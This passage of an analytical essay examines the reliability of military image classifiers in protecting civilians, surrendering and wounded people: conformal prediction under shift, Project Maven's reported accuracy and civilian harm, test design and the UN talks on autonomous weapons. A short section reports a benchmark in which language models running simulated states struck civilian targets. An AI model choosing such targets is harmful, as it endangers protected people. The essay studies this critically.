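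*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that guarantees for each class also hold when base rates change, because they do not depend on how common each class is. *Powerful batch conformal prediction for classification* (2024) demonstrates this with animal pictures. The calibration images were 60% dogs, 30% cats and 10% birds, while the test images were 60% cats and 40% birds. A single cutoff for all the animals could miss the promised coverage by a wide margin, but separate cutoffs for each animal met it.

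| Method | If only the base rates change | If members of a class look different |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated confidence score | Wrong until someone corrects it | Can be far too high |
| Certified abstention threshold | Guarantee can fail | Guarantee can fail |
| Conformal lists with one cutoff | Guarantee can fail | Guarantee can fail |
| Conformal lists with a cutoff for each class | Guarantee holds | Guarantee can fail |

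Mehrtens and colleagues tested conformal prediction on tissue images from clinics that had not supplied training data, and coverage fell below the guaranteed level. Recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from the new clinics restored it. An army would need to know the true status of people in each new area to recalibrate in the same way.

Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three families of vision-language models on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, then tested them on sketches. Average coverage was about 86%, against a target of 90%, but it was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the classes and zero for the worst class. Using the photographs to set a separate cutoff for each class did not help the worst class, because those cutoffs were nearly unrelated to the ones needed for sketches.

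Results on the photographs also gave almost no indication of which classes would fail on the sketches. Larger models recognised more of the sketches, but the most accurate one still had coverage below 70% for 11% of the classes. With 15 labelled sketches per class, coverage of the worst class rose to about 53%, and the fullest recalibration raised it to 75%.

Sharma and Dutta also tried abstaining whenever a list had more than five labels. With the model CLIP, this left 47% of images, and coverage among them was 88%. The other images still needed another way to get a label. The method has no obvious equivalent in a system with only two classes.

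These tests used objects, but their results apply fairly directly to protected persons. In a new town, a system could keep its overall coverage near 90% while omitting "protected" from the list of possible labels for every surrendering soldier, and the tests at home might not reveal this.

### Passing the case to a person

When a system abstains, it usually passes the case to a human reviewer. That helps if the reviewer has information the classifier lacks. A reviewer might watch a longer recording, check a second sensor, ask a hospital where its ambulances are, or know that farmers in the area walk home with hoes at dusk.

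If the reviewer has only the same few dozen pixels as the classifier, enlarging them will not make a hoe recognisable. Doubt then remains, and under the doubt rule the person counts as a civilian. In such cases that default protects the person, and a review in which the reviewer guesses after the classifier abstains could be worse than no review at all.

Reviewers may also simply accept the machine's suggestion. Suppose a classifier would mislabel 95 protected persons as combatants but abstains on 75 of them, and the screen still shows reviewers "probably combatant" in each of those 75 cases. If reviewers accept the suggestion four times out of five, they label 60 of the 75 as combatants. With the 20 people the classifier mislabels without abstaining, the total is 80 errors, compared with 95 without abstention.

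The four-in-five rate is invented, and an army would have to measure the real one with its own reviewers. It could show them cases whose true status it knows, some with a wrong suggestion and some with none, and compare their answers. Subtle errors may be the hardest to catch. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that AI-generated battle plans in a US Air Force experiment contained subtle mistakes, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. A plausible wrong label on an image could be just as easy to overlook, though the experiment involved plans rather than images.

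Involving a person in a strike decision does not guarantee that anyone checks the target against current information. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 170 people, mostly students. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, an essay critical of the Air Force, attributes the strike to an AI system's use of data from before the school opened, and says the people involved in the decision did not check recent satellite images. By that account, old data caused the failure rather than image classification, though the essay does not establish how far the people relied on the AI system.

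Reviewers also need time to examine the cases a system declines to classify. If fog makes a cautious system decline to classify half the people in view, its operators may be tempted to lower the confidence threshold or approve cases in batches.

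## Field use and the comparison with human observers

Project Maven is a US military programme that uses computer vision, software that recognises what an image contains, to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone and satellite footage. It began in April 2017, and a targeting system built around it is now used across the US armed forces. Much of what the public knows about its accuracy comes from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Independent checks are difficult because the programme has long been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests, as Kraus (2026) notes in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book.

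### The first detections in Somalia

The Maven team sent its first algorithms to Somalia in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the team chose the country partly because a failure there would attract less attention. The software examined each video frame separately, so it could find an object in one frame and lose it in the next, making its marks flicker on the screen. It also marked far too much. The analysts found the marks distracting and soon stopped using the software.

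The team then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a blob, because a blob could cover an object on the person's shoulder, such as the hoe in the village road example.

According to Kraus, more than half of the software's detections were wrong even after the operators began to find it useful, so its precision was below 50%. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), another review of the book, mentions clouds labelled as flying school buses and, in Afghanistan the following year, trees labelled as people. Labelling a tree as a person wastes an analyst's time and could lead to a strike on empty ground, but it doesn't count towards the false-combatant rate because no actual person is mislabelled.

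During one live raid, an algorithm found someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Software with poor precision can evidently still find people whom analysts miss. The detection did not show whether the person was a fighter waiting to ambush soldiers or a civilian hiding from the raid.

### The published accuracy figures

Most of the figures below come from Manson's book and interviews. *Point, click, destroy* gives the result for Afghanistan, and an interview in The Wire China covers the Philippines and Ukraine. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays the range for unfamiliar terrain. York (2024), in *NYT*, attributes the comparison with soldiers to Bloomberg. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats the early claim of 80% from the news site Defense One.

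| Setting | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Middle East, a week into combat trials | About 80% accuracy on people, vehicles and building types |
| Somalia, early use | More than half of detections wrong |
| Unfamiliar terrain, first models | Below 30% accuracy, at times below 10% |
| Afghanistan | 70% success |
| Philippines | 30% accuracy or lower |
| Ukraine, before retraining | 10% to 30% |
| Comparison reported in 2024 | 60% for Maven, 84% for soldiers |
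| Snow, reported in 2024 | 30% for Maven |

These results probably measure different things, so they don't form a trend. The Somali figure describes precision. The 84% and 60% are more likely to be recall, since York describes them as how often soldiers and Maven correctly identify a tank. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same two percentages for "objects", so readers could easily assume that they cover people too. Neither account gives the number of images, the number of false alarms or the time allowed.

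Some of the labels used to train the early models were also poor. Manson told The Wire China that the first volunteers from the military services labelled images inconsistently, and that some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on them.

The drops in scores in new places are still persuasive evidence of distribution shift in real operations, because they are large and have plausible causes. In the Philippines, people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow and could not tell intact tanks from tanks with their turrets blown off. The scores began to recover after the team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms.

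That remedy is harder to apply to protected persons, whose right label is in doubt far more often than a tank's.

All these figures are from 2024 or earlier, or describe models from that time, so they are a poor guide to the software of late 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says the current system helped US forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. It also says the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no accuracy figure to support this. Manson was less positive about a recent effort to recognise Chinese ships, telling The Wire China that accuracy was still lower than anyone wanted, despite an enormous amount of data.

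### A vehicle at Barisha

In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Citing Manson's book, Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack.

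A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. He lost his right arm, and both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, the attack hit three civilians even though the software correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was in deciding who was inside it. In a test of vehicle detection, this would count as a success for Maven and a failure for the human observers. Without that detection, Barakat's friends might have lived, since the commander might not have known the vehicle was there.

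### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi also examined civilian harm in Somalia with Airwars, a British group that records casualties of air strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the version on Airwars's site, dates Maven's arrival at Baledogle airbase to December 2017. The table compares the two years before that date with the two years after, using the counts that Bot Mutiny relays. Deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

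| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilians killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths. The higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

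The increase in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be due to chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the true share had not changed and the strikes were independent, a gap between the two shares at least this large would appear roughly a quarter of the time.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Nation's *Inside the Secretive US Air Campaign In Somalia* reports that the new directive let US forces kill anyone they deemed a member of the insurgent group al-Shabaab, whereas for most of the Obama presidency a suspected member also had to be a threat to the United States. Lower-level commanders could also approve strikes.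 A correct label could therefore lead to an attack that the earlier rules would have forbidden.

Strikes were rising before Maven arrived. Defense One's *US Airstrikes Soar in Somalia* (2017) quotes a November count of 17 strikes in a little over five months under Trump, compared with 29 in more than seven years under Obama. Operators at first disconnected Maven, so the software may have played no part in some of the strikes counted after it arrived. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

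Even the number of casualties is disputed. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that its air strikes and raids in Somalia over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties (The Intercept, 2020).

Shabibi concludes there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the counts, but they don't show that classifier errors increased harm either. Maven could have contributed to more deaths without mislabelling anyone, by helping US forces find more targets. To separate these effects, investigators would need to know which strikes relied on a detection, how the software labelled it and who was actually there.

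### Strikes in Iraq and Iran

In February 2024, an official at US Central Command said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets of recent strikes in Iraq. The US military later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) describes him as the first civilian killed in a series of strikes that officials had acknowledged were AI-assisted. The admission does not establish whether the software mislabelled something or al-Rawi was near a correctly identified target.

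No published evidence links the 2026 strike on the school in Minab to an error in image classification. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports that the school building was inside a naval compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, which fits the explanation that the attackers used old data. Hudson, writing while the investigation was still open, notes that Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, but that statement is too broad to show what image recognition contributed to the Minab strike.

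### How often do people get it wrong?

Human observers also misidentify people, sometimes with deadly results. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) begins with three American strikes. The 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz killed 42 people, and a 2019 strike killed dozens of women and children; officials called these strikes mistaken or accidental. A drone strike in Kabul during the rushed withdrawal of August 2021 killed ten civilians, including an aid worker.

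*Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), a study from the US research organisation CNA, analysed thousands of incidents to find out how civilians were harmed in Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen. In one, a pilot mistakenly linked information about a threat to a place where there were civilians and friendly forces, and attacked them, an error the study calls a "misassociation". A classifier that labelled everyone in the picture correctly might not have prevented the attack, because the pilot was mistaken about which place the information referred to.

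Studies of this kind can help designers choose which mistakes to work on, but they can't supply an error rate for human observers. Incident records leave out the civilians whom observers recognised correctly, so the total number of protected persons assessed is unknown. Fifty incidents, each involving one protected person mistaken for a combatant, would mean a false-combatant rate of 5% if observers had assessed 1,000 protected persons, but 0.05% if they had assessed 100,000.

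Supporters of Maven argue that software could catch some of these mistakes. One team member wrote that the ten civilians in Kabul would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone cameras sooner. Another, recalling a friendly-fire incident in 2011, told Manson that "[t]he machine can't be worse than a human", but Bloomberg's figures for tanks contradict this. The claim about Kabul may be true, depending on what the observers there got wrong. Software could have warned them about people they had not noticed, but a box labelled "person" round the aid worker would not have corrected a false belief that he was a threat.

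*Point, click, destroy* provides the supporters' best example. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst saw a shepherd walking into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to notice him. When the team later ran Maven on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second.

Forty seconds can decide whether a civilian lives, so this advantage matters. But it is one case, and the account doesn't include the number of false detections Maven made in the same video. Software that marked nearly everything, as the first version in Somalia did, would also have found the shepherd almost immediately.

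### Conditions for a fair comparison

The Maven team had trouble saying whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. It also argued that the two do different jobs, since software can scan far more territory and people can then check what it finds. The Modern War Institute (2026), at the US Military Academy, writes that algorithms can work at a larger scale than people but are not necessarily more accurate.

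A fair test starts with images in which the organisers know everyone's true status, and they must choose the images before anyone knows how the analysts or the software will do on them. Otherwise, examples in which people failed can make poor software look good. Suppose there are 1,000 people in the footage, analysts find 84% of them, software finds 60%, and one side's misses are unrelated to the other's. (The percentages are borrowed from the tank comparison, only as an illustration.)

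| | Software finds | Software misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts find | 504 | 336 | 840 |
| Analysts miss | 96 | 64 | 160 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

There would be 96 true stories like the one about the person in the bushes, in which the software found someone the analysts missed, even though it was much worse than they were overall. The software would still be a useful assistant, because it and the analysts would together find 936 people. It would add less if it tended to miss the same people as the analysts, for example those in deep shade.

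The comparison should also allow the analysts and the software the same amount of time, and the software's time should include the work it creates for people. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. At that rate, a town five kilometres on each side would yield 250 false detections. An analyst who needed 20 seconds to dismiss each one would spend about 83 minutes on them.

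The classifier and the human observer must choose from the same classes, including "cannot tell". In the shepherd's case, the analyst recognised a civilian, while Maven is reported only to have detected a man. That is an easier task, and it would not by itself have given the crew a reason to hold fire.

The test must also give a mistake the same weight whether the software or a human analyst makes it. Overall accuracy does not show how many protected persons each mislabels, so testers can set the software's threshold so that it recognises the same share of combatants as the analysts do, then compare the share of protected persons that each labels as combatants.

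Tests should also include analysts working with the software, because armies use it that way and analysts may simply accept its labels. One officer described agreeing with Maven's detections in quick succession, saying "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Sometimes the realistic alternative to software is that nobody reviews the footage. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones sometimes filmed around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to CSIS. If an army used software to search such footage for civilians near a planned strike, even a detector with modest recall could find some it would otherwise have overlooked. Searching the same footage for new targets, however, would create a risk that any civilian in view is mislabelled as a target.

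## Turning legal protections into test requirements

Even a fair comparison between software and human observers produces only error rates. An army still has to decide whether the software's rate is low enough, and no treaty sets a maximum error rate. Article 41 forbids attacks on people who have surrendered, but engineers can't test a classifier against that rule until someone decides whom to film, which labels count as wrong and how many wrong labels are too many. Each of these choices can hide legally important errors, so lawyers and engineers need to make them together before testing starts.

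### A test for surrender

Seven decisions turn the rule on surrender into a test. The numbers here are only examples.

1. Rule: nobody may attack a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape.
2. Observable conditions: open hands in the air, a white cloth, or a weapon laid on the ground. Surrender by voice or radio leaves no trace in an image, so this test cannot cover it.
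3. Classes: "surrendering", "other protected person", "combatant" and "cannot tell", with a separate count of people the detector misses.
4. Metric: the share of surrendering people whom the system labels "combatant" at the last moment when an operator could still call off the attack, and the share it has not detected by then.
5. Operating envelope: one region in summer, by day and by night, from a ground camera and a drone, at three distances.
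6. Acceptance level: 95% confidence that the false-combatant rate is below 1% in every slice.
7. Response to failure: the army does not let the system label people in any slice that fails, and the software enforces that limit.

The metric includes a deadline because surrender begins at a particular moment. Suppose an operator can divert a missile until three seconds before impact, and in a staged trial 100 soldiers each raise their hands five seconds before impact, which gives the system two seconds to recognise the surrender. If it recognises 60 of the soldiers within two seconds and 95 within ten, a test that scored ten-second clips would report an error rate of 5%. In real attacks, 40 of the soldiers could have been hit even though they surrendered while there was still time to divert the missile.

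The organisers assign the roles, but some people told to surrender will not express it as clearly as the treaty requires. Several people with military and legal training can watch each scene from close by and judge whether the surrender was clear, before anyone sees the classifier's output. Testers should put the unclear cases in a separate subset rather than delete them, because deleting them would make the test easier than real conditions.

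The trial also needs people who are not surrendering but look as if they might be, such as a soldier waving to a comrade, holding a rifle overhead while wading through a stream, or throwing a grenade. Labelling them "surrendering" harms no protected person directly, but as with injury, an army that loses too many targets this way may require stronger evidence before the software applies the label, and so miss more genuine surrenders. Testers should therefore report false and missed surrenders at the same threshold. Some scenes should show a group in which only one person surrenders, because the software has to attach the gesture to the right person.

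Two camera positions, two times of day and three distances make 12 slices. At 300 error-free cases per slice, the trial needs 3,600 staged surrenders, spread over many volunteers and places so that the cases are independent.

### Injury, emblems, doubt and children

The table applies the same method to four other kinds of protection. For each, the operating envelope and acceptance level would take the same form as for surrender.

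| Protection | What an image may show | Comparison cases | Main errors to count | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Collapse, wounds, lack of movement | Soldiers asleep or in ambush | Incapacitated people labelled "combatant" | No automatic label for motionless people |
| Emblem | A red cross, crescent or crystal | Medics whose emblem is hidden; other soldiers from the same army | Medics labelled "combatant", with and without a visible emblem | Check medical locations by other means |
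| Civilians in doubt | Ordinary clothes, tools, phones, sometimes rifles | Fighters who look the same | Civilians labelled "combatant"; definite labels without enough evidence | Treat the person as a civilian |
| Children | Height, proportions, face | Short or crouching adults | Children missed or labelled "combatant" | Search for children by other means before any attack |

Testing how a classifier handles doubt is unusual because the image may not show whether a person is a civilian. Organisers could film matched pairs, for example a herder and a fighter with the same clothes, rifle and movements. The classifier has no legitimate way to tell them apart. If it labels both "combatant", it has mislabelled a civilian, and if it labels only the fighter "combatant", it has probably been lucky or used an unintended clue from the filming. The right output for both is "cannot tell", which the system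 must then treat as "civilian".

The rules on distinction do not give children a separate legal status, and a child who takes a direct part in hostilities can lose protection from attack, as an adult civilian can. Testers still need to count children separately because detectors have missed them more often than adults. They can use street footage to measure how many children a detector misses, but staging children as battlefield casualties raises ethical problems, so part of the test may have to use simulated figures.

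Lawyers writing such tests could take some scenes from a field manual on autonomous weapons by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the manual contains realistic scenarios on land, at sea and in the air, each with questions to guide a legal analysis. The answer to a question such as whether a particular figure is hors de combat could become the true label for a staged or simulated scene. Testers would still have to choose the metric, the sample size and the pass mark.

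### What an image test leaves out

Proportionality cannot be a class in an image classifier. Article 57 requires attackers to compare the civilian harm they expect with the military advantage they anticipate, and that advantage depends on their plans and on what else is happening in the war. Two bridges, each with nine civilians nearby, could look identical in pictures but require different decisions if one carries the enemy's only supply route and the other leads to an abandoned depot.

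Testers can check the information a commander uses to judge whether an attack is proportionate, though a good test result would not ensure that the commander judges correctly. If the software counts four civilians by a bridge when there are nine, the commander will underestimate the harm an attack could do. A test can measure how often the count is too low, by how much, and whether the people missed are mostly children or wheelchair users.

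An image also cannot establish whether another precaution was feasible, whether a man without a uniform has a continuous combat function, or whether a driver knows there is a bomb in the vehicle. The requirements for a classifier should list these as things it cannot determine. Otherwise, someone who sees "lawful target" on a screen may assume that it has determined them.

### A benchmark for language models

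Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, turned parts of targeting law into metrics for language models rather than image classifiers. The study put the models in charge of simulated countries in a crisis and recorded which targets they chose. The Civilian Target Rate and the Dual-use Target Rate measure how often the models chose to strike civilian objects and objects with both civilian and military uses. Two other metrics record the average and the highest simulated number of non-combatant casualties from the chosen strikes.

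The experiment ran 90 simulations, set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. All three models chose civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. The average casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that stopped after one decision would not have shown this increase.

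The benchmark measures compliance with the rule on targets separately from tolerance for harm, and image tests could sensibly do the same. It reports the number of simulated casualties but does not assess proportionality. However, the models picked from a prepared catalogue of actions, so they did not have to recognise anything in an image. They failed by choosing a civilian object, whereas a classifier fails by mistaking a protected person for a combatant. Drinkall also cautions that strategic decisions rarely have one right answer, and that public models cannot be used to predict how systems adapted for military use would behave. All three models are now old.

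The benchmark has no pass mark. Drinkall concludes that choosing between models means choosing an acceptable level of legal and moral risk. Armies make this choice when they buy an image classifier, even if they don't record it.

### How many errors are acceptable?

The law sets no acceptable error rate because its rules govern how people conduct particular attacks. They require attackers to do everything feasible to verify each target, and forbid them to attack a soldier they should have recognised as wounded. An error rate describes thousands of cases together, so passing a test cannot make an individual attack lawful. An operator who sees that the "combatant" on the screen is a child carrying a stick must stop the attack, however low the classifier's error rate is.

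An army needs a standard for deciding whether to use a classifier. It could compare the classifier with a reasonable human observer, compare it with the best feasible alternative, set a fixed error ceiling for each class, or decide that no error rate is acceptable when a machine selects people as targets. The first three standards can lead to different decisions about the same classifier, as the table illustrates with invented false-combatant rates and a 5% ceiling.

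| Condition | Careful observer | Best feasible alternative | Classifier | Passes against observer? | Passes against alternative? | Below ceiling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3% | 1% | 2% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Night | 12% | 4% | 8% | Yes | No | No |

Comparing a classifier with a reasonable observer fits the law, which already judges attackers by what they should have recognised in the circumstances. It would also be strange to reject software that protects more people than careful soldiers do. However, an army would first have to measure how often its own observers mislabel protected persons. The standard would also be easy to meet at night, when people see badly and protected persons are in most danger.

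Comparing error rates also does not account for how many people are assessed. If analysts assess 200 protected persons a day and label 2% of them as combatants, they make four errors a day. If software has half that error rate but assesses 5,000 protected persons a day, it makes 50. The software passes the comparison but exposes more than ten times as many people to attack.

The best feasible alternative might be to wait for daylight, send a second drone, or have two analysts review the software's labels. This standard is closest to the duties of verification and precaution in Article 57. It also rises as better methods become available. But what is feasible depends on the time available, the risk to troops and the equipment nearby, so testers cannot determine this in advance for every attack. An army could also deliberately choose a poor alternative, such as unobserved artillery fire, which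 would make almost any classifier look good by comparison.

A fixed maximum error rate for each class is much easier to check. An army can publish it, put it in a contract and apply it to every version of the software. Because each class has its own limit, a low error rate for ordinary civilians can't compensate for a high one among the wounded. The objection is that any particular number is arbitrary, since the treaties give no basis for choosing 1% over 2%. Commanders might also come to treat the limit as a number of mistakes they are allowed to make, and checking a very low limit for a rare group may require more test cases than anyone can stage.

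The ICRC takes the last position for autonomous weapons. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes prohibiting autonomous weapons whose target profile represents people or that are triggered by a person's presence. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations, including against wounded, sick or surrendering combatants. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The status of these objects does not depend on how they are being used at the time, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a civilian bus again when the weapon arrives.

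This position removes the need to set an acceptable error rate, and the lack of strong evidence on how well classifiers recognise surrender and injury supports it. Some of the ICRC's reasons would still apply even if classifiers made very few errors in military trials. The ICRC expects that police forces might use such weapons, armed groups or criminals might acquire them, and people might modify them.

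Russia disputes the need for new limits. Its delegate told a UN meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce the harm from their use, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript. The statement included no test results. If a fair test proved the claim, a ban would lead to some deaths that the weapons could have prevented.

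A ban on machine-selected human targets would also leave decision-support systems in use, in which a person chooses the target after software has labelled it. For those systems, a fixed ceiling for each class seems the best minimum requirement, because testers can apply it before anyone is at risk. Commanders should also have to use a better alternative whenever one is feasible. The classifier in the table would fail that second requirement by day and by night.

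### Legal review and retraining

Article 36 applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article prescribes no method, sample size or test, and does not require the state to publish the result.

The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflict in 2019* (2019) describes states as responsible for ensuring that new weapons are capable of lawful use. That standard alone is easy for a classifier to meet, because a system that recognises surrender at 30 metres in daylight may be capable of lawful use there and dangerous at 300 metres after dark. A useful review therefore needs the error table for each subset of the test data, the classification threshold, a list of untested conditions and the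 exact software version. Its approval should cover only that version, under the operating conditions those results support.

A review that starts when the product is finished comes too late to influence many of the relevant choices. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis in law at the University of Essex, examines the stages before deployment and aims for what it calls "compliance by design". It treats data as a key point for intervention and discusses their accuracy, their diversity and the use of proxies. For the design stage, it examines whether developing machine learning to target people is permissible at all, what responsibilities developers have, and whether Article 36 reviews suit these systems. The last chapter is about uncertainty, since the software's outputs are probabilities.

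For the surrender test, engineers working through these stages would ask during data collection whether the images include one-armed surrenders, and during design whether any class covers them. Either omission is easy to correct then, but after a failed trial they may have to collect new footage and start again.

Afina also asks whether Article 36 covers AI-enabled targeting systems at all. A program that draws boxes on an analyst's screen is harder to classify as a weapon than a sentry gun is, and a state could decide that it needs no review. That would be a poor reason to leave the program untested, since a wrong box can contribute to the same kind of attack.

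Even a thorough review can go out of date quickly. Afina argues for an iterative process, and retraining makes one hard to avoid because an update meant to fix errors on one subset of images can cause errors on another, as retraining on dark images did in the rescue-drone experiments. If a supplier updates a classifier every week, nobody will repeat a test that needs 3,600 staged surrenders for each update.

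Part of the solution is to keep the footage from the first trial and run each new version of the classifier on it, which takes computing time but no new volunteers. The footage must stay out of the training data, and the developers should not see which cases failed, or they may fix those cases without improving the classifier in general.

Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. Suppose the true false-combatant rate in one slice is 1%. The classifier then has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of making no errors in 300 cases. If the supplier makes ten trivial updates and tests each on 300 new people, the chance that at least one version passes is about 40%, even though none is better than the original. Reviewers therefore need to see every attempt, including the failures.

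When a classifier moves to a new theatre, its software stays the same, so an army may see no reason to repeat the review, even though Project Maven performed poorly at first in unfamiliar terrain. Footage from the old theatre is also of little help in testing the classifier for the new one. Armies should therefore repeat the review whenever the software changes or the classifier moves outside the conditions in which it was tested. In an urgent deployment, this will delay use or restrict the classifier to tasks in which a wrong label cannot contribute to an attack.

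### American and British requirements

The main US policy on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires further tests after software changes, in addition to the realistic and adversarial testing mentioned earlier. It sets no maximum error rate for recognising civilians, the wounded or any other class of people.

The directive's reach depends on which systems count as autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons. This was still disputed when Tan (2026) called for an update to the Pentagon's definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Image classifiers used only for decision support could fall outside these definitions.

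The British Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 (2024) covers AI across defence, so it can apply to decision-support software as well as weapons. It also does not specify acceptable error rates for different classes of person, so in practice the people responsible for each project set them.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. From 2024 to 2026 a group of government experts tried to agree on elements of a possible new instrument. The requirements for testers changed considerably between drafts.

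The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025) included legal reviews, measures against bias in datasets, and testing with "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". This draft also provided for a new review after modifications that significantly affect how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. It did not specify error rates by class. The list of measures began with "should", and *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports objections in January that this wording made legal review and testing mere recommendations, even though AI systems are continuously updated.

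Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted to delete the word "significant" and cautioned against testing based on simulations. The case for deleting the word is persuasive for classifiers, because engineers often can't know whether retraining has significantly changed how well a classifier recognises wounded soldiers until they have tested the new version on images of them. If the word stays, a state could skip the test that would have shown the need for a review.

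A July 2026 draft was stronger. According to the ICRC, it called for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments" and required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable. This wording set no numerical threshold, but a lawyer could have used it to ask for one.

The final report, which the group adopted in September, no longer mentions reliability. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says that the report also drops predictability, explainability, traceability, and references to design and development, and that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening the text. The report keeps the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and the need for human judgement and control. In the United Nations transcript, the group's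 chair says the risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

Understanding a weapon is a weaker requirement than making it reliable. An army could learn from careful tests that its classifier labels one wounded soldier in ten as a combatant. It would then have met the duty to understand the weapon, but using the classifier could still be unlawful.

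In November 2026 the treaty's review conference had to decide what to do with the report. Most participating governments wanted binding rules, but the convention works by consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m. the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts, and by 3:30 a.m. the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

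JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts now have a mandate to develop an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it is binding. The Swiss presidency called this a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Løvold, who favours a treaty, thinks states that are serious about the matter will have to pursue it elsewhere.

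Under the new mandate, the experts could still restore the July wording on reliability or add error rates for each class of protected person. Any one state can block either change, but individual armies can act without consensus. According to a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute briefing listed by UNODA, procurement is when states specify how people and machines will work together, conduct legal reviews and carry out assurance. A defence ministry could include in its next contract a maximum error rate for wounded and surrendering people and the right to test every update.

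## Whether a fallible classifier can satisfy the duty of distinction

A classifier that meets the error limits in a contract will still label some protected persons as combatants, and the army using it will know this in advance. Many critics of autonomous weapons think sending such a system to attack people would breach the duty of distinction. Nathan Wood, who studies the ethics and law of war at the Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that it would not necessarily do so. The dispute is about weapons that select targets without further human input, so it applies only indirectly to decision-support systems.

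### Why known errors might be lawful

Wood's argument has five steps:

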